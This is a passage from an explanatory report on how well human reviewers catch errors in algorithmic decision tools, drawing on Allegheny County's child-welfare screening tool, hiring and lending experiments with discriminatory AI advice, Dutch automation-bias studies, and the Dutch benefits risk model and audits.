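The same research group visited the hotline in July 2021 to watch and interview nine call screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another case, staff screened in a low-scoring report because a possibly dangerous relative was visiting, which the tool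 could not take into account. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener recommend against investigating a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody. These cases show the value of review better than the fault does, because even a correctly calculated score would have missed the deciding fact.

Staff based other disagreements on guesses about how the tool worked. The county told them little about this so that they could not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They experimented anyway, for example by leaving a relative out, running the tool and then adding the relative back. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

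Many of the staff's guesses about what affected the score were right, but some were wrong. Staff believed larger families scored higher, but having more children lowered the score. Some thought receiving welfare benefits raised it, although the county had removed benefit records from the model in 2018. A screener who discounts a high score for that reason is correcting a fault that no longer exists. Keeping the model's workings secret may have prevented some manipulation, but it also made it harder for staff to override scores for sound reasons.

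Staff were also looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent too drunk to look after a child, while the tool predicted events up to two years away. One caseworker said that many children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse. Comparing staff with the tool on foster-care placements therefore judges staff partly on a prediction they were not trying to make.

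### Pressure on the people who override

Supervisors overrode some of the mandatory flags. Cheng and colleagues found that they screened out 21% of children with a flag, and figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply a rate of 34%. The two studies cover different periods, and only the second is limited to flags that staff actually saw.

But supervisors who overrode a score had to write down their reasons, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Staff knew of no official limit, but several thought they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to see that most high-risk reports went to investigation. Some staff admitted following the score against their own judgement. An investigator who complained about a pointless visit could not find out the reason for it, because investigators do not see scores.

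The written reasons were also meant to help the county improve the tool. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they often got no reply, or one explaining why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. If so, the 2016–17 data may come from the period when staff were most willing to disagree with the tool.

Turnover could have the same effect. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. By 2021, four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. In 2016–17, staff screened in about 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, many of which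 should have scored higher. The default to screen out low-scoring reports was added after the fault had ended, so a supervisor would now have to reverse it to screen in some of those families.

More recent evidence suggests that child welfare workers do not blindly follow risk scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context. This may protect families from inaccurate scores, but caseworkers who explain away every disagreement will also reject accurate ones.

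### The county's case for the tool

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a county-commissioned study by Stanford University researchers, who compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Staff had become less likely to investigate low-scoring children and much more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. A separate study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which the county also cites, found a significant reduction of 46%.

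Both reductions are much larger than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 points in the data that end in May 2018. Later versions of the tool and the new defaults may have helped, but the pandemic and other policy changes make the cause hard to isolate. The Stanford researchers used reports of abuse as a comparison, because staff must investigate those whatever the score. The share of investigations that led to a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% among the abuse reports, so the tool probably didn't cause the drop.

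*Better Together?* (2025) provides firmer evidence about cause, from a field experiment with a similar tool in another county. Giving staff access to the score reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. But like the Allegheny evaluations, the experiment tested what a score adds to human judgement and did not measure how often people catch the score's mistakes.

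The county concludes that the tool has improved screening. Part of its evidence is that, before 2016, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. This argument is partly circular, because the tool's model defines which cases are high-risk. Closer agreement with the model is an improvement only if the model predicts danger well.

### Objections that staff cannot settle

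The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use in October 2026. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 paper states more exactly that the model estimates whether a judge will order the child's removal from home. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and the agency's own decisions affect whether a removal happens.

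Critics also object to the records used to calculate the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes reported legal scrutiny of the tool's use of disability information. It also relays the criticism that data from public mental-health and drug services partly measure poverty, because families who can afford private treatment do not appear in them. The tool's creators have defended the use of these data on the grounds of accuracy. The county has also said that, when the tool still used benefit records, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. This rebuts the claim that receiving benefits always counted against a family, but it does not address the criticism that the tool uses records of public treatment and has none for wealthier families who are treated privately.

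Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined official and community documents about the tool and two police surveillance programmes. They found agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge in the county's records of "community engagement", but no families whose data the tool scores. They argue that the county's evaluations measure accuracy and racial gaps but don't examine whether signs of poverty should count as risk, and they credit staff, not the score, with the smaller racial gap. A screener can decide that an old therapy record is irrelevant to one child's safety, but only the county's managers can remove such records from the model.

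## Experiments on whether reviewers resist bad recommendations

The Allegheny researchers could study wrong scores only because the software happened to be faulty, and they had no right answers to check staff decisions against. An experiment can supply both wrong scores and right answers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The team asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices, and gave about a third of them advice from an AI that discriminated by gender and nationality.

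### Sums, loans and two kinds of advice

The team first recruited 528 people from the general population to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed before anyone chose between them.

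They then trained software to predict that performance. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A discriminatory "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

The professionals, whom the study calls deciders, each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. Of these deciders, 460 worked alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's. Before choosing, they stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred, so that the researchers could compare their choices with their preferences. The researchers told deciders who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them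 to discriminate.

A decider's bonus depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had done, and the discriminatory AI predicted this better than the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the discriminatory AI was about 92% accurate for lending, compared with 85% for the fair one. Resisting the discriminatory advice therefore cost deciders money, but following all of it would have earned them less than one euro more on average.

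### Followed equally, and seldom

When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap deciders saw, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Deciders were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The overseers gave both AIs equally little weight, which explains two apparently conflicting statements by EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre's policy unit. *Fair decision-making* (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow advice from either AI. The conference paper concludes that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when following it would give better results, so the later statement is not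 a finding of blind obedience, though it is easy to misread as one.

The deciders' results were also poor.

| Average result | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deciders alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Deciders with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Deciders with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Discriminatory AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |

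Deciders who worked alone did no better than chance, and access to an AI did not improve their choices. The AIs' advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested them only on the same 528 people whose data had trained them. This does not affect the finding that deciders rarely took the AIs' advice.

The deciders' reasons for rejecting the AI's advice are less clear. Among deciders without an AI, the applicants' characteristics and their similarity to the decider explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. Some deciders may have weighed the AI's advice and distrusted it, but others may have found the task confusing or clicked through 12 pairs without much thought. Neither the coin-toss results nor the 55% figure can separate these groups.

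### What the fair AI did not fix

Deciders who worked alone slightly favoured women. The researchers' estimates imply that these deciders chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This gap disappeared with the fair AI. It reversed with the discriminatory AI, mainly because male deciders now favoured men.

The fair AI removed the average gap between men and women but not the deciders' own biases. Deciders who had said they preferred men still chose men more often than those who had said they preferred women, and these preferences affected choices about as much as they did without any AI. A manager who monitored only the average would see equal treatment, even though each applicant's chances still depended on which decider reviewed the application.

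The results for nationality were worse. The discriminatory AI made deciders less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian deciders, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. German deciders remained biased against Italians when they used the fair AI, because its grades ignored nationality and so did nothing to offset their existing preference.

The advice had little influence, but it could still change who got hired because the original gaps were only a few percentage points wide. A small shift in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to close or reverse them. An agency's staff could therefore disagree with the software often and still make decisions that reflect its bias.

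### What the deciders said afterwards

Deciders rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. People may not know how much a recommendation influenced them, which is a reason to be cautious about the interviews in which managers and staff say human oversight works.

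The team then interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them, all from the Italian part of the study, joined group workshops. Most were comfortable with AI that processed data but less so with AI that guided a decision. They doubted that software could judge an interview, and several wanted information that the experiment had left out, such as a CV or the applicant's family circumstances. They also wanted to know how the applicants they chose had turned out, and when they should override the AI.

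When fairness and company policy conflicted, participants generally sided with the company. One banker said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The participants were volunteers from a much larger sample, so their answers suggest explanations but don't show how common each one was. Still, an employee who thinks the employer wants a discriminatory result has little reason to override it. In separate workshops, outside experts and Commission policymakers called for checks on the outcomes of AI-supported decisions, because checking only the AI would miss any bias the overseer added.

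The Joint Research Centre's percentages come from experiments on hiring and lending, so they are not a reliable guide to how often officials would accept a wrongful refusal. An employer picks the better of two applicants, while a benefits caseworker decides whether one person meets conditions set in law. The caseworker can often ask for more evidence, has no profit to protect and must give reasons that a tribunal may examine. The more useful finding for government is that experienced professionals treated a discriminatory system no differently from a fair one, even with a warning and complete freedom to override.

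### Teachers, stereotypes and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for research on government algorithms to take cognitive biases seriously. In experiments in the Netherlands, they separate two biases that could undermine review. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

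Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. This does not mean that participants rejected the algorithm's prediction. A comparison between two advisers cannot show whether people defer too readily to any official-looking advice.

A second experiment repeated the first and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice predicting poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Following advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. In fraud detection, it could lead reviewers to dismiss a weak flag against one claimant but uphold an equally weak flag against another who fits a stereotype.

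In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant. If the scandal was the reason, the protection may fade as staff leave and memories weaken.

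### Police officers who trusted what they already thought

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers, who together completed 294 short scenarios. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the places. Earlier interviews with police had established which place most officers would consider sensible. For the cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars.

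Officers' average trust in the AI's advice was about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the advice matched professional judgement. When it did not, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, with the odds rising by a little over a quarter for each extra point of trust.

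The researchers conclude that automation bias seems to be less of a risk in front-line police work, which is reassuring if officers' instincts are good. But the scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the officers were resisting bad advice or good advice. At the extreme, favoring advice that matches one's own view makes the advice useless. With only two locations to choose from, an officer who accepted only such recommendations would always go where he would have gone without the AI.

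Reviewers have the most trouble catching errors that fit their expectations. If a fraud model flags people for frequent changes of address, and the investigator also considers such changes suspicious, the investigator is likely to accept the flag even when it is wrong. A reviewer from another unit, with different experience, might be more likely to question it.

More recent studies have tested people close to public service. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public and counted following incorrect advice as automation bias. The rate was below 10% in both groups. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which software misses a problem and the person does not look for it, such as a benefits underpayment that is never flagged to a caseworker. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally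 biased system* (2025) tested retired police officers on a predictive-policing tool and found that explanations combining text and images raised their trust without improving their decisions.

### When a pair does worse than one of its members

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who made decisions with an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to examine how common this is. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Pairs tended to gain when the person was stronger than the AI and to lose when the AI was stronger.

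A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can make its decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the reviewer working alone is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 cases, with the AI right in 27 and the reviewer right in seven. To improve on the AI, the reviewer has to correct more errors among those seven cases than they add among the 27. A reviewer who overrides half of the 34 at random will correct three or four errors and add 13 or 14, so the pair will be right in about 80 cases.

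The numbers are the same if the person is right in 90 cases and the AI in 70, and the person defers to the AI in a random half of their disagreements. Yet in the meta-analysis, pairs tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to take advice. If so, an agency gets the least from review when it puts inexperienced staff in charge of software that outperforms them, which is also where it most hopes to save on expertise.

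The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. As software improves and reviewers' skills stay the same, the AI will outperform the reviewer on more tasks. Agencies still have reason to keep the reviewer, because even accurate software can apply an unlawful rule or use an outdated record. Experiments with a fixed set of facts rarely include such failures.

Later work also questions how well short experiments predict behaviour in a real office. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm's recommendations more closely when a larger share of cases includes them. Under that model, a trial that provides recommendations in half the cases would underestimate how closely the judge follows them once every case has one.

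*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) extends the argument to changes over time. Reviewers might grow more compliant, stop reacting to alerts, or learn when to trust the software. A 12-choice experiment could not have detected any of these changes. If reviewers grow more compliant with a better-than-chance algorithm, an experiment that randomly gives advice in some decisions and withholds it in others underestimates the algorithm's effect, and the error grows as the experiment goes on. Both papers use models of behaviour, so they show what could go wrong with a trial but not how real caseworkers change.

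### Why the results differ

The results seem to depend a great deal on who takes part and what task they are given. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and asked them about subjects in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. The sample is small, but the Dutch results fit the pattern.

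The overall rate at which reviewers are misled also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was good. Among wrong recommendations alone, the rate would have been about 14% if half of the advice had been wrong, and about 34% if a fifth had been. If bad advice is rare, the overall rate can therefore be low even when reviewers are easily misled by it.

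Errors may be much rarer in the software governments actually use than in an experiment. A caseworker who reviews 20 cases a day will see two errors a day if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only one a week if it is wrong 1% of the time. After several hundred correct recommendations, the caseworker can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, and will find it hard to keep checking as if it were not.

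Time pressure left the medical experts' rate of harmful changes at around 7% but seemed to make their estimates less accurate. The study reported only descriptive figures on this because too few usable assessments remained for a proper statistical test. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an agency that counts wrong decisions without measuring the size of the errors could miss harm caused by a heavy workload. In benefits, for example, the same number of mistakes might produce larger false debts.

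Reviewers also need a basis for disagreeing with a recommendation. The deciders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the six characteristics that the discriminatory AI used, so their overrides could reflect little more than taste, guesswork or a different weighting of the same facts. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, could check a score against the caller's account and the county's records.

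Feedback might help reviewers learn which recommendations to reject, but it does not guarantee that they will. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had even less to learn from, because nobody told them between choices how their applicants had performed. Most caseworkers are in a similar position unless an applicant appeals.

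Disagreeing also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, rejecting the advice took no more effort than accepting it, because deciders simply clicked on one applicant or the other, wrote no justification and had no supervisor counting their overrides. The Dutch caseworkers who use Avola and the supervisors in Allegheny County must explain why when they depart from the software, so such officials may accept bad recommendations more often than that experiment's 55% suggests.

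## Dutch benefits algorithms: what auditors found and what they could not check

In the experiments, reviewers saw the software's advice and could follow or reject it. Staff at the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, reviewed tens of thousands of applications selected by a risk model, but saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Their reviews still harmed many applicants, although not seeing this information should have protected staff from automation bias. Investigators later reconstructed much of how the model worked, but learned far less about whether staff had decided the cases correctly.

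### A score between 0 and 1

The Dutch benefits agency pays benefits as advances and reclaims any excess later, so an unnoticed error can leave a family with a large debt. To find errors before payment, the agency ran its risk classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on applications for rent benefit and childcare benefit.

*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model scored applications. Staff trained it on applications that earlier reviewers had found correct or incorrect. The software compared the two groups on indicators such as income, benefit debts, number of children and the distance between home and nursery, and gave most weight to the indicators that best separated the groups. Parents who paid only a small share of their childcare costs often scored higher, because reviewers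 had found more errors in such applications. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

The agency sent the highest-scoring applications to staff for manual review, and the number sent depended on how many reviewers were free. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the cut-off at the 100 highest-scoring applications, but also cites the agency's statement that reviewers in principle saw everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The agency later counted about 26,000 selected childcare applications over 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual monthly number.

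Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and also unlawful because the agency could have used less intrusive data. The agency had removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news site, the authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for privacy violations in the childcare-benefits scandal.

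The score could still have reflected nationality after one indicator was removed. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) disclosed that the model had also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency's impact assessment described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. The letter reports that staff reviewed about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

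### How review added to the harm

Reviewers checked each selected application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People already receiving a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

Suppose a single mother asks for more childcare benefit because she has started working longer hours. The model gives her a high score, and the agency withholds the increase while the nursery's bills keep arriving. She posts the documents the reviewer requests, but the agency loses them, and the reviewer cuts her benefit because the file is incomplete. The case is invented, but the ministry acknowledged that the agency had lost evidence, and that it wrongly corrected benefits when documents did not arrive or staff failed to record them properly. Until the end of 2019, staff also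 applied the rules so strictly that they could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs.

A mistaken correction could also affect other families. The agency added reviewed cases to the model's training examples, so if it labeled a valid application "incorrect" because payslips were lost, the model could have learned to score similar applications higher. The agency also trained the model on some randomly selected applications, which would have reduced the distortion from reviewing mostly high-scoring cases but would not have corrected reviewers' mistakes.

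Hiding the score prevented reviewers from deferring to it, but also left them with no particular fact to check, so they could not clear a case by showing that the suspicious detail had an innocent explanation. In 2021 the agency tried a different selection method on 500 rent-benefit applications. Both the reviewer and the applicant learned why an application had stood out, for example because the stated rent had changed three times in quick succession.

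### A sample of 2,400 files

The agency examined its reviewers' work in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 of them for rent benefit, and reviewers had cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. This rate does not show how accurate the model was, because staff also cut benefits when papers were missing, so a cut does not prove that an application was wrong.

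Agency staff who had not handled the model's cases examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 from other checks. Two outside professors advised them. The law required reviewers to ask for the missing information, send a reminder if they received no reply or an incomplete one, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed.

| Files selected by the model | Request sent | No full reply | Reminder sent |
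|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Childcare benefit (600 files) | 448 | 221 | 71 |
| Of these, benefit stopped (100 files) | 92 | 88 | 6 |
| Rent benefit (600 files) | 423 | 186 | 44 |

In 82 of the 100 files where staff stopped childcare benefit, the parent had not fully answered the request and got no reminder. In some work processes, staff sent a reminder but stopped the benefit at the same time, so the reminder did not help. As in Michigan, a missing reply counted against the claimant, but in the Dutch cases a person made the decision.

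Thirty of those 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them (70%) succeeded. Nobody established how many of the other 70 would have succeeded if they had done the same.

Reviewers could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review. They used the mark in 37% of the model's files, and in 91 of the 100 files where they stopped childcare benefit. Their instructions did not say clearly when to use it. One purpose was to prevent people from undoing the review's outcome, so a parent who had lost her benefit over a missing document could expect another check when she tried to correct the problem.

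The agency found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly than others, and the childcare-benefit figures support this. Staff sent even fewer reminders to the comparison group, people selected because they received large amounts, doing so in 14 of the 197 cases without a full reply. Excluding files chosen because the person was already a recognised victim, about 29% of people in each group were later officially recognised as victims of the childcare-benefits scandal. These are not rates for all applicants, because the agency sampled equal numbers of each outcome. Still, the similarity between the groups suggests that much of the harm came from how staff handled cases, whichever method had selected them.

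The comparison has weaknesses. The finance ministry had disclosed that the agency also used the model's prepared data for the large-benefit selection, so the two methods were not fully independent. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable because staff had often checked those people shortly before. The other checks also had the same faults as the model, so finding that the model was no harsher than they were offers little reassurance.

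The study also deliberately did not assess whether the model had selected the right applications or whether staff had decided them correctly. The agency argued that the law and the available information might have changed too much for a fair reassessment. Without a correct answer for each case, nobody can calculate what share of incorrect applications the reviewers caught or how often they decided a correct one wrongly.

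### Missing records and unreliable answers

The data protection authority had trouble establishing even basic facts about the model because the agency had not documented how it trained it before March 2016. The authority could confirm from later records that the model had used nationality from that month on, but for the three years before, it had to rely on what the tax administration told it.

In July 2013 a member of staff ordered a monthly count of benefit applications by nationality to spot organised fraud. The employee later deleted the searches, citing privacy rules. One result survived in a colleague's files, but the authority could not establish whether the searches had run every month or what anyone had done with the results.

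The government's written answers were not a reliable substitute for inspection. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The agency's director conceded in April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that the agency had not used the model in its investigations of organised fraud. Four months later the ministry reported that staff had added the model's scores to assessments that could lead to such investigations. Staff had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections and in work on terrorist financing. The consulting firm PwC later found that this wider use had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

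Parliament's inquiry committee on fraud policy reported in February 2024. According to the agency's summary, the committee found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, that it violated the rights to equal treatment and privacy, and that its use stigmatised people. The committee also criticised the agency for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

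Of about 26,000 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (about 12%) led to the label "intent or gross negligence", compared with 1% for rent benefit. The label could deny a parent a personal repayment plan. In some periods, a debt above a set amount led to the label automatically, so a large mistake could be treated as deliberate. The agency applied this rule after the review, so an investigator would not have found it even with a perfect copy of the model.

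### Nine algorithms and three passes

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, drew up its own, broader framework because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls, and considers ethics in all four. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues note in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that demand for oversight had grown after a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, another fraud-detection system. The Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that the algorithms examined up to then were not black boxes, so auditors could analyse them if agencies kept the right records.

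The Netherlands Court of Audit then tested nine algorithms in current use, so it did not test the discontinued risk model. It found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

| Task | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Met all requirements |
| Matching traffic fines to number plates | Judicial collection agency | Met all requirements |
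| Checking benefit payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Met all requirements |
| Awarding rent benefit | Benefits agency | Weak IT controls |
| Awarding COVID-19 business support | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Weak IT controls |
| Assessing state pensions | Social Insurance Bank | Weak IT controls |
| Forecasting where crime will occur | Police | Several failures, including no check for bias |
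| Checking passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Several failures; could not verify the results itself |
| Checking whether foreign nationals are already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | Several failures; no agreement on who was responsible for what |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An audit trail is of little use if nobody knows who could have altered it. The Identity Data office and the migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what, so there could easily have been a fault that nobody took responsibility for.

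The Court chose algorithms with a high impact and a high risk of careless use, so the six failures do not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail. The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

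A pass also did not mean that officials were deciding cases correctly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the rent benefit system pays automatically when an application clearly meets the conditions. If the application does not meet them, or the case is unclear, an official decides. None of the failures in the table concerns that official. With better IT controls, the benefits agency could have passed even if its officials were still refusing people who qualified.

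### A survey, a helpline and the probation service

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 organisations about their AI systems. They listed 433, of which 120 were in use, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. For 35% of the systems in use, or about 42, the organisations did not know whether the system performed as intended. Sometimes nobody had set a goal to measure it against.

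The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their systems, and only 5% of systems appeared in the national algorithm register. The low share in the register is less alarming because many systems were experiments or internal tools, such as speech-to-text software. But the organisations had classified the risks themselves, and the Court saw an incentive to classify them as low. One organisation told the Court that it expected to reclassify some systems "when we get round to the actual classification", according to slides by Algemene Rekenkamer (2024).

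The benefits agency has since had problems with an algorithm meant to help people. It has used *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious defects. It was concerned that colleagues looking for misuse could read the advisers' notes of conversations with parents. An audit that tested only whether the algorithm found the right parents would have missed this. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), relaying a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant on 5 December, says that the agency still uses the algorithm and has yet to register it.

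Other agencies have similar problems. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service in February for using faulty algorithms to estimate the risk of reoffending.

### What the Avola register left out

Algorithm registers are meant to let citizens and watchdogs check what the government does. De Troya and colleagues tested this on the entry for Avola, a rule engine that helps caseworkers in one municipality assess welfare eligibility. The entry lists the data Avola uses, the laws it applies and the ways to complain. According to the entry, the caseworker makes the final decision. For the data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments, the entry contains only the word "Yes".

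The researchers mapped the people and checks around Avola using this and other public information. In separate three-hour workshops, two municipal employees, and then two ombudsman researchers and two people from civil society organisations, marked what was missing or unclear. The researchers combined the six maps and analysed the result with a method from safety engineering. In this method, analysts start with a loss, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, map who can prevent it and what information those people receive, then identify which actions, or failures to act, would let it happen.

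The civil society participants wanted to know who had taken part in the assessments, when they took place, and whether the results still applied to the current version of the software. They also asked whether the incident reports that the municipality sends to Avola's supplier concern technical faults or individual residents. The entry also doesn't mention the time pressure, written justifications and quality checks that one participant suspected of discouraging overrides. These conditions matter because a caseworker who has five minutes per file and must fill in a form for every disagreement may not have the final say in practice.

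The two ombudsman researchers were less interested in the map, and cared more about what happens to the resident than about how the system works. One said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

The municipality let De Troya and colleagues read the fundamental-rights assessment. In their interview questions, they quote it as stating that Avola went into use without "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm". A resident who saw "Yes" in the register would probably have assumed that such tools were in place. An employee attributed the assessment's gaps to a lack of expertise or resources.

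No caseworkers, Avola developers or benefits applicants took part in the study. Watching caseworkers for a few days, or recording how often they depart from Avola and what happens when they do, would show whether the suspicion about overrides is right.

### The model and the work around it

An agency can disclose all the evidence about a model, including its code, weights, training data and test results, but almost none about the human work around it. Evidence about that work includes reviewers' instructions and caseloads, the letters they sent, the reasons they gave and the outcomes of objections.

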